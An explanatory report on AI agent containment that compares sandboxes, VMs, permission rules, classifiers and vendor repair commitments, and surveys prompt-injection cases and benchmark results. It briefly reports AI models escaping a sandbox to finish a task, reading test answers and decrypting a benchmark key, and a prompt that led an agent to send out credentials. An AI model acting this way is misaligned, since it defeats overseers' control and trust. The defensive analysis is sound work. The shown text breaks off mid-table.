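# Which AI control measures are real boundaries and which are speed bumps

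## The safeguards around an AI agent and what they guard against

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. Companies that deploy agents use safeguards to prevent, limit or detect harmful actions. A safeguard can be a line of instructions, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, a prompt that asks a person for approval, or a virtual machine that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer. Engineers intend some safeguards to stop an action whatever the model tries, while others only make the action rarer, slower or easier to notice. This report covers which safeguards would still hold if the model worked against them.

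The difference between a real boundary and a speed bump matters more as agents gain access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic splits the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but every new permission increases the possible damage.

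The rest of this report uses the example of a developer running a coding agent in a project folder on a laptop. A file outside that folder, in the developer's home directory, holds a cloud account credential that the agent's task does not require. The laptop has a network connection. The agent could do harm in many ways, such as deleting files or slipping a flaw into the code, but the simplest to trace is letting a stranger get the credential.

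### The path of a tool call

A language model only produces text. A separate program, the agent software, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command to run. If the model requests a command, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software before it is executed, and many safeguards operate at that stage.

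Suppose the model is about to propose a shell command that would read the credential and send it to an outside server. The system prompt is standing text that the operator places ahead of the user's request, so it can influence what the model proposes but cannot inspect the command. An instruction never to open credential files works only as far as the model follows it, and the same is true of safety training. Codex includes a message that describes the sandbox to the model, but the message does not enforce the sandbox's limits. Anthropic likewise explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries but do not change what the software allows.

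After the model requests a tool call, Claude Code runs any hooks that apply. A hook is a program that the agent software starts at a set point, here just before the tool call runs. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the program receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can examine the full text of the command. It can block the call by exiting with a particular code. If the hook crashes with a different error code, the call usually goes ahead, unless the hook's owner has configured failures to block it. Some hooks pass the decision to a model instead of running fixed code.

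Permission rules compare the requested call with patterns that the user or an administrator wrote. Claude Code enforces these rules, and the model cannot override them. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask a person, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule, and a hook's approval does not override a deny rule either.

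When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, a person or a classifier decides. With human approval, the software displays the command and waits, so the check depends on the reader's attention and knowledge of shell commands. A classifier is a model that reads the proposed action and returns a decision, which the software enforces. Claude Code's version is auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes as the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. For many users, a model therefore now reviews actions that a person used to approve. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can make no progress. Codex has a comparable reviewer, which receives the planned action and some recent context, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of its internal use of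 Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that this reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox without requesting approval.

All these checks govern whether a command runs. Other safeguards limit what the command can reach once it is running. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, similarly distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask. OpenAI gives Codex a separate setting for each.

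In a process sandbox, the operating system restricts a command and every process it starts, refusing forbidden operations however the command is written. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic says that when a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files unless the user blocks access to them. The agent's built-in file tools, hooks and local tool servers all run outside this sandbox.

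A container can hold the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks, and give it a separate view of the file system. Processes in the container can open only the files that the operator has placed or mounted there. The operating system kernel enforces this limit, and the container shares that kernel with the host machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. Anthropic ranks a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code. If the operator mounts only the project folder, the command in the example has no credential to read.

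The network filter acts last, when data is about to leave. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested hostname against a list and refuses the connection if the user's settings do not permit it. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check the data's destination but cannot inspect the contents. With the sandbox on and its defaults unchanged, the example command would read the credential, but the proxy would stop it from sending the credential out unless the outside server were on the list or someone approved it.

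Whatever happens, the result goes back into the prompt, and the cycle starts again. Tool results also need checking because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. Anthropic can run these results through a small classifier before they reach the model. Logs cover the whole cycle. OpenAI records prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network filter's decisions, and after an alert an AI triage agent examines these records for its security staff. A log doesn't block anything by itself, but someone reading it may be able to revoke a stolen credential before the thief uses it.

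### Where the harm can start

Anthropic separates three sources of risk. The first is user misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do something harmful through malice or carelessness, such as telling it to bypass an annoying check. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The third is external attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, files or network access. They may use conventional attacks on the agent's software, or prompt injection, which plants text that the model treats as instructions.

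An AI agent can misbehave without malice. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark well enough to decrypt its answer key. In the company's experience, stronger models misread situations less often than weaker ones but find more ways around restrictions, including unwritten ones, so better average behaviour may not reduce the risk. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, without escaping its sandbox, during a test with network access on and cyber safeguards off.

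In the example, all three sources can produce the same tool call. The developer might paste in instructions without reading them. The model might try to use the credential because a deployment step failed and the credential would fix it. A file in the project might contain planted text. Anthropic ran an internal exercise in February 2026 that mixed these sources. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but also told the agent to send the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The colleague meant no harm and the model was following its user's apparent wishes, so a safeguard that looks for departures from the user's intent had nothing to catch. The exercise tested only one prompt, so it doesn't give a general success rate for such attacks, but it shows that a model with no hostile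 aim can do what a hostile one would do.

Designing safeguards against an adversarial model, one assumed to be trying to get past them for whatever reason, is practical because the designer doesn't need to work out who is at fault. For example, keeping the credential out of the agent's environment protects equally well against a careless user, a misbehaving model and an attacker. Microsoft makes the same assumption about ordinary Windows programs. It treats the separation between the Windows kernel and non-administrative programs as something that must withstand all of those programs, though most of them are harmless. Anthropic designed the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to cover the possibility that Claude will at some point act in a misaligned way. A company can take this precaution even with a model it considers well behaved.

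The assumption has drawbacks. Cowork at first ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up left the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The isolation also kept out the endpoint security software that corporate customers use to monitor their machines. A safeguard that fails against an adversary can still be useful. Rules against well-known destructive commands catch honest mistakes, which is why UT Austin's slides class them as "guardrails against accidents".

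### Boundaries, speed bumps and what they rest on

A boundary separates two levels of trust and is supposed to hold whatever the less trusted side tries. In the example, the less trusted side is the model and every process it starts, and the credential is on the more trusted side. A virtual machine that mounts only the project folder puts a boundary between the two sides.

A speed bump, such as the instruction never to open credential files, makes a harmful action rarer, slower or harder, but nobody expects it to stop a determined adversary. That instruction is also a model-layer control, which is a safeguard that works through a model's behaviour or judgement. Safety training and classifiers are model-layer controls too. A deterministic control applies fixed rules and does not depend on a model's output.

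A permission rule can be deterministic without being a security boundary. A rule that denies a certain shell command gives the same result for the same text every time, but different text can run the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading the credential file applies to the agent's file tools and to common commands that name the file, but it doesn't stop a script from opening the file.

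How much a boundary should be trusted depends on its trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a system, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. For the process sandbox on the developer's laptop, the TCB includes the operating system kernel, the sandboxing tool, the network proxy and the settings that name the permitted paths and hosts.

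When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can ask to retry it outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier may approve the retry, and an existing allow rule for that command approves it without a prompt. With these settings, the sandbox's security depends on the operating system and also on whoever or whatever approves the retry, which could be a tired developer, a fallible classifier or a loosely written rule. An operator can turn retries off. Cowork's original design did not have this problem because the agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception.

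The model must also be unable to tamper with the trusted computing base. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to the agent's own settings files, even when they are inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them could widen the agent's permissions for the next run.

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Without isolation, the example agent's blast radius includes every file the developer can change, and the credential extends it to whatever the cloud account permits, which may be worth far more than the laptop. A virtual machine with only the project folder mounted limits the blast radius to that folder's contents, plus anything that can leave through permitted network destinations. A credential with fewer permissions, such as read-only access to a database, reduces the blast radius even without isolation. Blast radius also depends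 on the model's ability. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's blast radius too high.

### Three ways of drawing the line

Vendors and laboratories take three main positions on what should count as a real boundary. The first comes from software vendors, who must decide which bug reports deserve a security update. They define a boundary as a separation that the vendor undertakes to repair when someone breaks it, and Microsoft publishes a list of such boundaries for Windows. The second, prominent in Anthropic's engineering work, is that something outside the model must enforce a boundary, so that it still holds after every safeguard that relies on a model's judgement has failed. The third puts less weight on the label and attributes safety to the whole set of layers, including detection and response. OpenAI's combination of sandbox, approvals,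 rules, network policy and logs for Codex is a good example.

Different definitions of a boundary can lead to different judgments of Claude Code's process sandbox. Anthropic's documentation first describes it as a boundary that the operating system enforces, then cautions that it is "not a complete isolation boundary". Someone who relies on the vendor's commitment would want to know whether Anthropic treats an escape as a flaw to fix. Someone who insists on enforcement outside the model would accept the kernel's part in the sandbox but object to the classifier that can approve a retry. A defender who relies on all the layers together would want to know how often a harmful action gets past the sandbox, the reviewer and the people reading the logs before anyone can stop it.

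## The view that a boundary is what the vendor undertakes to repair

When a vendor learns of a way out of one of its sandboxes, it must decide whether to send every customer a fix or leave the problem for a later release. Microsoft publishes the test it uses to make that decision for Windows. Warfield, writing for the Microsoft Security Response Center in September 2018, explained that the company wanted researchers and customers to know which kinds of flaw would get a security update. Under this test, a boundary is a separation whose failure Microsoft treats as a defect in its product.

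### The two questions

Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance for a reported flaw in a current version of Windows if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. It usually releases these on the second Tuesday of the month. If a flaw doesn't meet both conditions, Microsoft by default considers it for the next version of Windows and issues no update, though it may make exceptions.

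Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data that it trusts to different degrees, and the October 2024 revision of its criteria names ten. Each has a stated goal that a researcher could show is not met. The goal of the kernel boundary is that an ordinary program without administrator rights cannot access or tamper with the kernel's code and data. The user boundary is meant to stop one user of a machine from accessing or tampering with another's code and data without authorisation. The virtual machine boundary is meant to keep a guest on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, away from the code and data of other guests. The AppContainer boundary is meant to confine a program in that Windows sandbox to what its assigned capabilities permit.

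The answer to the second question depends on a severity scale that runs from Critical to Low. Microsoft rates a flaw as Critical if it lets a guest virtual machine run code on the host. A flaw is Important if it only lets the guest read the host's memory, or if it lets a Windows Store app run code outside its container without any action by the user. A flaw that reveals only whether a particular file exists is Moderate. Microsoft doesn't specify in the criteria which rating is high enough to warrant an update, so an outsider can't always predict the answer.

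Warnings also affect the rating. On client machines, Microsoft's Critical rating covers compromises that happen during common use without a warning or prompt. If a prompt appears first, the flaw is generally rated Important, regardless of how good the prompt is or how likely the user is to click through it. That rule suits software that rarely interrupts anyone, but a coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and a prompt that nobody reads lowers the severity as much as one that people study.

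### Features that Microsoft repairs and features that it does not

Security features build on boundaries to protect against particular threats. Microsoft intends to repair flaws in a feature, as it does for a boundary, if it expects the feature to have no limitation by design that would prevent it from achieving its goal. Microsoft calls features that help but may have such limitations defence-in-depth features, and by default it does not repair bypasses of them.

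| Class | Example | Goal | Does Microsoft intend to repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Kernel | Programs without administrator rights cannot access or tamper with the kernel | Yes |
| Boundary | User | One user cannot reach another's code and data without authorisation | Yes |
| Boundary | Virtual machine | A guest cannot reach another guest's code and data | Yes |
| Security feature | BitLocker | Nobody can obtain encrypted data from the disk while the device is off | Yes |
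| Security feature | Windows Defender Application Control | Only code that conforms to the device's policy can run | Yes |
| Defence in depth | AppLocker | Unauthorised applications do not run | Not by default |
| Defence in depth | User Account Control | Programs make no unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | Not by default |
| Defence in depth | Address space layout randomisation | An attacker cannot predict where a program's memory lies | Not by default |

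User Account Control shows a dialog asking for consent before a program changes the whole system. Microsoft neither promises to repair bypasses of it nor pays bounties for them, although it looks like a barrier. Microsoft's commitment also leaves out address space layout randomisation, which moves a program's memory to unpredictable places so that an attacker who has found a memory flaw has more trouble using it. Microsoft's reason for leaving out such features is that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself. To get into the device, the attacker must also have a flaw in a real boundary or use another technique, such as tricking the user.

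That reasoning is weaker for an agent, which is already running on the machine with the user's permission. Planted text in a file may be enough to make the agent act for an attacker. The attacker then has access that Microsoft's argument assumes is hard to get, and a defence-in-depth feature may be the only remaining protection.

Safeguards with the same purpose can differ in whether they count as boundaries. Application Control and AppLocker both restrict which programs can run, but Microsoft undertakes to repair bypasses only of Application Control, and not those that use programs the policy permits. A coding agent needs a shell and usually some language interpreters, so an administrator has to permit the programs that could do the most damage.

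### Components that people mistake for boundaries

A Windows component is a boundary only if Microsoft names it as one. Microsoft also lists a few non-boundaries, because people commonly mistake them for boundaries. One is the Windows Server Container, which shares a kernel with its host. Microsoft does not intend it for situations where tenants on the same machine may attack one another, and recommends Hyper-V Isolated Containers for those. An operator who assumes that a model is adversarial has a potentially hostile tenant, and Microsoft has promised to repair an escape only from the Hyper-V kind, which the virtual machine boundary covers. The normal Windows boundaries still apply inside a Windows Server Container, and an unprivileged program there should not be able to gain administrator rights.

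Microsoft also does not treat the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel as a boundary. Administrators can turn off security features and uninstall updates, so Microsoft counts them as part of Windows' trusted computing base. The same applies to programs run with administrator rights, so if the developer in the running example launches the coding agent that way, the kernel boundary no longer protects the machine from it. The boundary does apply to administrators in the case of the Secure Kernel, a separate kernel that Microsoft added to the kernel boundary in 2024.

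If a defence-in-depth feature relies on something that Microsoft does not repair by default, Microsoft does not repair the feature by default either. Its example is the Shielded Virtual Machine, which is meant to protect a virtual machine's secrets from a malicious administrator or malware on the host. That protection works only if an administrator cannot compromise the kernel or a certain process that Windows guards with a feature called Protected Process Light. Microsoft does not commit to preventing either, so it makes no commitment for Shielded Virtual Machines.

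The same rule applies to the process sandbox in Claude Code when a classifier can approve retries outside it. If a vendor promised to repair escapes through the operating system but treated the classifier's mistakes as ordinary model error, it could not, by Microsoft's logic, call the sandbox and classifier together a boundary.

### Agents with their own Windows account

Suppose the developer runs the coding agent in the usual way, under the developer's own account and without a sandbox, and the agent reads the cloud credential and sends it to a stranger. Microsoft's user boundary separates one user from another, but the agent is acting as the user who owns the credential file. The network boundary is meant to stop unauthorised outsiders from reaching into the device, but here a program that is allowed to use the network sends data out. The credential has leaked, yet no boundary on Microsoft's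 list has failed and there is no Windows flaw to repair.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's applications. The agent runs under its own standard account in an "agent workspace", which has its own desktop and limits the agent's view of what the person is doing. Microsoft says that it built the workspace on "recognized security boundaries" and will defend them under its servicing criteria. It does not name the boundaries in that post, but the separate account and desktop suggest that they are the user and session boundaries. The workspace was in private preview in late 2025.

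This commits Microsoft to repairing any sufficiently severe flaw that lets the agent break out of its account and into the person's. The commitment doesn't cover what the agent does with files it is allowed to use. In the experimental preview, the agent could use some of the person's ordinary folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and anything else open to all accounts on the machine. It could therefore read a copy of a developer's credential in Documents, but would need the developer to grant access to one stored elsewhere in the home directory. If planted text led the agent to send the copy in Documents to an outside server, the agent would be using only access it already had. In the same post, Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document can override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft.

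### Microsoft Execution Containers

In June 2026 Microsoft previewed a more general tool for containing agents, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). According to *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a developer writes a policy defining what the agent may reach, and MXC enforces it with one of several isolation mechanisms. Process isolation is fast and suits coding agents. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also planned to add micro-VMs (small virtual machines) for riskier work because, it said, language models were developing the ability to escape sandboxes.

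In the project's README file, Microsoft warned developers that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, found the same sentence in the official code repository two days after the launch. Microsoft said it expected the underlying sandboxes to change and knew of cases where the policies its software generated were "overly permissive", which it planned to correct before general release. The preview also lacked features that mattered for simple policies. On Windows, a developer could not yet block access to listed paths or filter network traffic by host.

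The warning is compatible with Microsoft's own list, even though AppContainer is on it, and Holmwood's reading of the source code helps to explain why. The default Windows mechanism uses the strongest of three methods that the machine supports. Two of them create an AppContainer directly, and the newest passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call. In every case, MXC first has to translate the developer's policy into Windows settings. If the translation grants too much access, the AppContainer enforces a bad policy. A program that reads a file under such a grant has not escaped, because the AppContainer goal covers only what lies outside the container's assigned capabilities. Microsoft could therefore treat the sandbox mechanism as a boundary without giving the same assurance about the profiles that configured it.

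Session isolation had a similar problem. Holmwood found an emergency filter in the code that discards requests to share certain top-level system folders with the agent. Windows applies access granted on a folder to everything inside it, so one careless request could have given the agent access to most of the disk. According to a comment in the code, the proper fix belongs in Windows itself. The separate account was a recognised kind of boundary, but the protection it gave depended on a temporary list in another program.

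Companies adopted MXC while the warning was in force. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced local sandboxes built on MXC for its Copilot coding agent on the day of the MXC preview. It told users they could experiment while staying in control of what Copilot could access. This reasonably describes a useful safeguard, but a user could easily take it as a stronger assurance than the README offered. InfoQ (2026) advised security teams not to treat the preview as a final and complete boundary.

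eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported on 9 October that MXC was generally available on Windows 11. Microsoft had removed the warning from the README on 6 October, a day before the first stable release, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project. Some of the earlier gaps had closed by then, and MXC could enforce denied paths on Windows. The notes' author found that no isolation mechanism had changed along with the warning, however, and still recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents. The micro-VM options remained experimental, and MXC could not filter network traffic by hostname on macOS.

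The end of the preview removed a warning, but it did not by itself turn every MXC profile into a boundary, because under Microsoft's default a new component is not a boundary until the company names it as one. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, does use the word, stating that "an agent cannot be its own security authority" and must run inside a boundary that the developer or organisation defines. Containment is designed to block a forbidden operation regardless of the model's output. Such language may carry some obligation, since Microsoft's severity guide recognises "security assurances", protections that customers have been led to rely on, explicitly or by implication. But the guide rates shortcomings in them as only Moderate and says that Microsoft may issue an advisory, which is a much weaker commitment than an update.

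MXC also runs on systems that Microsoft does not control. On Linux it uses a tool called Bubblewrap by default, and on macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt. Microsoft can correct how MXC translates a policy on those systems, but its servicing criteria cover only Windows, and Apple is responsible for repairing flaws in the macOS kernel. A developer could write one policy for Windows, Linux and macOS laptops and have a different party responsible for the boundary on each.

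### What Google pays for in Chrome

Google has backed its claim about agents in the Chrome browser with money. A browser's same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is roughly a site's address. An agent that compares prices on one site and fills a basket on another has to work across origins, so a hijacked agent could take private data from a site where the user is logged in and send it to an attacker's site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins that the agent may only read and another in which it may also click and type. A gating function must approve any addition to either set.

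Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the origins where the agent may both read and act. Parker says the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. The full design would restrict which sites could supply information as well as where the agent could act, so readers who assumed it was all in place would have overestimated their protection.

The reward programme pays up to $20,000 for serious vulnerabilities that demonstrate breaches of the system's security boundaries. A flaw that let an agent type into a site outside its approved set would be a clear candidate. The wording gives less reason to expect a reward if the agent bought the wrong item from an approved shop, because that mistake happens inside the boundary. As with Microsoft's criteria, a finding qualifies because it crosses a boundary, even if a mistake inside the boundary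 would do the user more harm.

Unlike most Windows boundaries, Chrome's gate depends partly on a model's judgement. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a model judges whether the site is relevant to the task. That model does not see the content of web pages, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. Google is willing to pay for breaches of this boundary, and someone who defines boundaries by the vendor's commitment can accept its reliance on judgement, but repairs are harder to verify. An engineer who finds a coding error can correct it and explain why that route is now closed. If a researcher finds an irrelevant site that the model approves, Google can adjust the model, but it will struggle to show that no other site would get through.

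### The dispute over Copilot

A dispute in early 2026 illustrates what this view may leave out. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four problems in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to a blog post by the company TecnetOne, they included direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt. Russell also reported a way around Copilot's restrictions on uploaded files and a way to run commands in the sandbox behind the assistant. He considered these vulnerabilities because they allowed risky behaviour. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities.

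Microsoft's position is easiest to defend on the sandbox report. A company puts code in a sandbox because it expects some of that code to be untrustworthy, so running a command there is not an escape unless the command reaches another customer's data or the host machine. Exposing a system prompt also does little harm if the prompt contains no secrets and enforces nothing. An operator who relies on a hidden instruction to protect data has a weak design even if nobody reads the instruction.

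Russell's side also has a good argument. Microsoft had some purpose in restricting uploads, and a way past the restriction defeats that purpose even if the user gains no new privileges. An indirect prompt injection is more troubling because the text that steers the assistant comes from a third party and the user may never see it. Leaking the system prompt does little harm, but it shows that an outsider's text can control the assistant, and the same control might do more damage in an assistant with access to email or files. A test that counts only the damage done in the demonstration will undervalue this kind of finding.

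Microsoft does repair some flaws of this general type. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the security firm Varonis found a chain of flaws that let Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft patched the flaws on its servers, and the chain has a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability. Taken with Russell's reports, the case suggests Microsoft does not rule out attacks merely because they manipulate a model. The important difference seems to be whether private data reached someone with no right to it. That is a sensible way to allocate engineers' time, but it means the company may decline to act on a weakness until somebody finds a damaging use for it.

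### How much a promise to repair is worth

This definition has advantages over a vendor's general assurance that a product is secure. Microsoft's list is public, so an administrator choosing between two kinds of container can look up which one Microsoft would repair if hostile code got out. A researcher can also test the promise by submitting a working escape and seeing whether an update follows, and a refusal would embarrass the company. Most importantly, a vendor that calls a weak mechanism a boundary must keep paying engineers to repair it and, where it offers bounties, keep paying the people who break it. That expense gives the vendor a reason to reserve the word for designs it expects it can defend.

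The cost also helps to explain why vendors are reluctant to make similar promises about a model's behaviour, since no company could sensibly commit to issuing a security update for every sentence that misleads its model. Parker calls indirect prompt injection an open challenge and considers a model that reads untrusted web content inherently vulnerable to it. Google says its layers together are meant to make attacks difficult and costly.

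But a promise to repair shows the vendor's intent and doesn't measure a boundary's strength. Microsoft lists "yes" for both AppContainer, which relies on the ordinary Windows kernel, and the virtual machine boundary. Yet it wants micro-VMs for high-risk agents because it regards a hypervisor as the stronger separation. An operator couldn't choose between the two from the list alone. The list can also make a defence look weaker than it is, since address randomisation has no repair promise but still makes many attacks harder.

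Repair also comes after the boundary has failed. Microsoft usually releases updates once a month, and an update doesn't recover a credential that has already been stolen. The process normally begins when someone reports the flaw, so the vendor's promise is most useful against flaws that honest researchers find first. An agent that discovered a way out of its sandbox while trying to finish a task would have no particular reason to report it, and an adversarial model would have an incentive to conceal it.

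Microsoft also qualifies its commitment. It intends to provide updates "where commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to decide whether to address a report based on its own assessment of the risk. It also decides what counts as a boundary. In 2019 it added Windows Server Containers and the administrator-to-kernel separation to its list of non-boundaries, and a year later it added the Hyper-V Administrators group. These changes may only have clarified what the default already implied, and in 2024 Microsoft expanded its commitments to cover the Secure Kernel and another virtualisation-based boundary. Microsoft dates each revision, so customers can at least see that something has changed.

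A vendor can weaken the protection without changing the list, because most of the goals forbid only unauthorised access, and the vendor's default settings help decide what is authorised. In the preview of Copilot Actions, the agent could open a limited set of the person's folders, such as Documents and Downloads, but needed permission to reach other files. If Microsoft had included the whole home directory by default, the user boundary would have been just as strong, but the agent could have read the developer's credential without crossing it.

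## The view that a boundary must be enforced outside the model

Google will pay for breaches of Chrome's gate on new websites, although a model makes part of the decision. Engineers at Anthropic, by contrast, treat anything that depends on a model's judgement as a way to make harm less likely, and they want the hard limit to come from software that works the same way whatever a model decides. Microsoft takes a similar position in its work on prompt injection but sorts safeguards by a different test.

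### What an agent tends to do and what it can reach

Anthropic groups its defences by whether they apply to the environment the agent runs in, the model, or the external content the agent reads.

Defences in the environment determine what an agent can reach. They include process sandboxes, virtual machines, file system limits and egress controls, which restrict where data can go when it leaves the machine. An operator who has set tight limits can relax other checks. For example, Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that developers can let the agent work without approving each action.

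Defences in the model include system prompts, safety training, and classifiers and probes that scan material such as tool results for planted instructions. Anthropic says these influence what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do. A language model picks each piece of its output from possibilities with different probabilities. Training and instructions make harmful choices less probable, but developers cannot confirm that the probability is zero for every text the model might read. A classifier has a similar weakness, even when it is a separate model from the agent, because it may misjudge an action unlike any in its training data.

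External content reaches the agent through web searches, plug-ins and connectors to services such as GitHub. Auditing a connector's code doesn't cover the data it later fetches, so a connector with no malware in it can still load a README file with hostile instructions. Anthropic's staff nearly created such a hazard after the phishing exercise of February 2026. They had shared the working prompt in the company's Slack when someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so they added a marker string that would show if an agent had picked up the text.

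Some defences against external content rely on a model, such as a classifier that scans a tool's results. Others work without one, such as read-only access to a database, which limits the damage even if the agent obeys a planted instruction. Anthropic advises designing containment in the environment first and steering the model second, because "the deterministic boundary is what gets hit when everything probabilistic misses".

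### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* classifies defences by whether they can guarantee a result. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but may not prevent or detect every instance. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the system contains a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can use them.

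It classes system prompts as probabilistic, along with Spotlighting, which helps a model tell the user's instructions from outside text. Spotlighting puts random markers around the outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it in a form the model can decode. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Ordinary code marks the text every time, but the protection depends on whether the model follows that instruction. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques, is also probabilistic.

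The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an injected instruction could leak a user's data through images in an assistant's reply. Microsoft blocked this route and gives the block as an example of a deterministic defence. It works whether or not the model has obeyed the instruction. Microsoft took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The guarantee covers only the routes Microsoft has closed, so an operator can't conclude from the word "deterministic" that other routes are safe.

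Microsoft attributes the uncertainty of probabilistic defences to randomness, such as in how a model chooses words, but a more basic cause is that nobody can list in advance the inputs a classifier will get wrong. An engineer can make a classifier return the same verdict every time it receives the same input, but it will then miss the same attacks every time, and an attacker who finds one of them can use it reliably. By contrast, if the credential file is absent from a virtual machine, anyone can predict the result of every command that tries to open it there.

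### Why the two distinctions differ

Anthropic classifies controls by where they act, while Microsoft classifies them by how they produce a decision. The two approaches agree about system prompts and about virtual machines, but several common safeguards fall between those two cases.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | How it reaches a verdict | What it guarantees against an adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
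| System prompt | In the model's input | The agent's own model decides | Nothing |
| Auto mode's classifier | Outside the agent's model, before an action runs | Another model decides | The software enforces the verdict, which may be wrong |
| Deny rule on a command's text | In the agent software | A fixed pattern | Commands that match the pattern do not run |
| Block on images in replies | In the application that shows the reply | A fixed rule | Data cannot leave by that route |
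| Virtual machine with only the project folder mounted | In the hypervisor and its settings | A fixed configuration | Other files stay out of reach unless the agent escapes |

On this view, a control is a boundary only if it follows fixed rules and limits what the agent can reach. Auto mode's classifier is outside the agent's model and can block its tool calls, but Anthropic still counts classifiers as model defences because a classifier is itself a model, and a mistake by it is enough to let an action through. A deny rule involves no model, but it only covers the wording of a command and doesn't change what the agent can reach.

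To be a boundary, a fixed control must be enforced outside the model and also outside anything the model could take over. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the machine. The other four depend on the guest, so an agent with those rights might be able to disable them.

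### What the prompt injection figures measure

Anthropic describes its model defences as strong and supports this with published results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. An attack in the benchmark succeeds if the agent follows a planted instruction. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to improve the next one.

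Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has more recent results. Gray Swan tested the model with a fixed set of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. For other developers' models, the lowest rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card also covers prompt injection. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

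These rates depend on the test as well as the model. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts when it came out. In the September system card, its rate was 4.8%. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and the testing setup had changed in other ways.

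Anthropic warns in the system card that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, so it also reports tests of Fable 5.1 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to attack models, and with attacks from professional testers in a browser. The extra safeguards in the table are probes, except in the browser test, where auto mode combines probes with its classifier.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios broken without | Scenarios broken with |
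|---|---|---|---|---|---|
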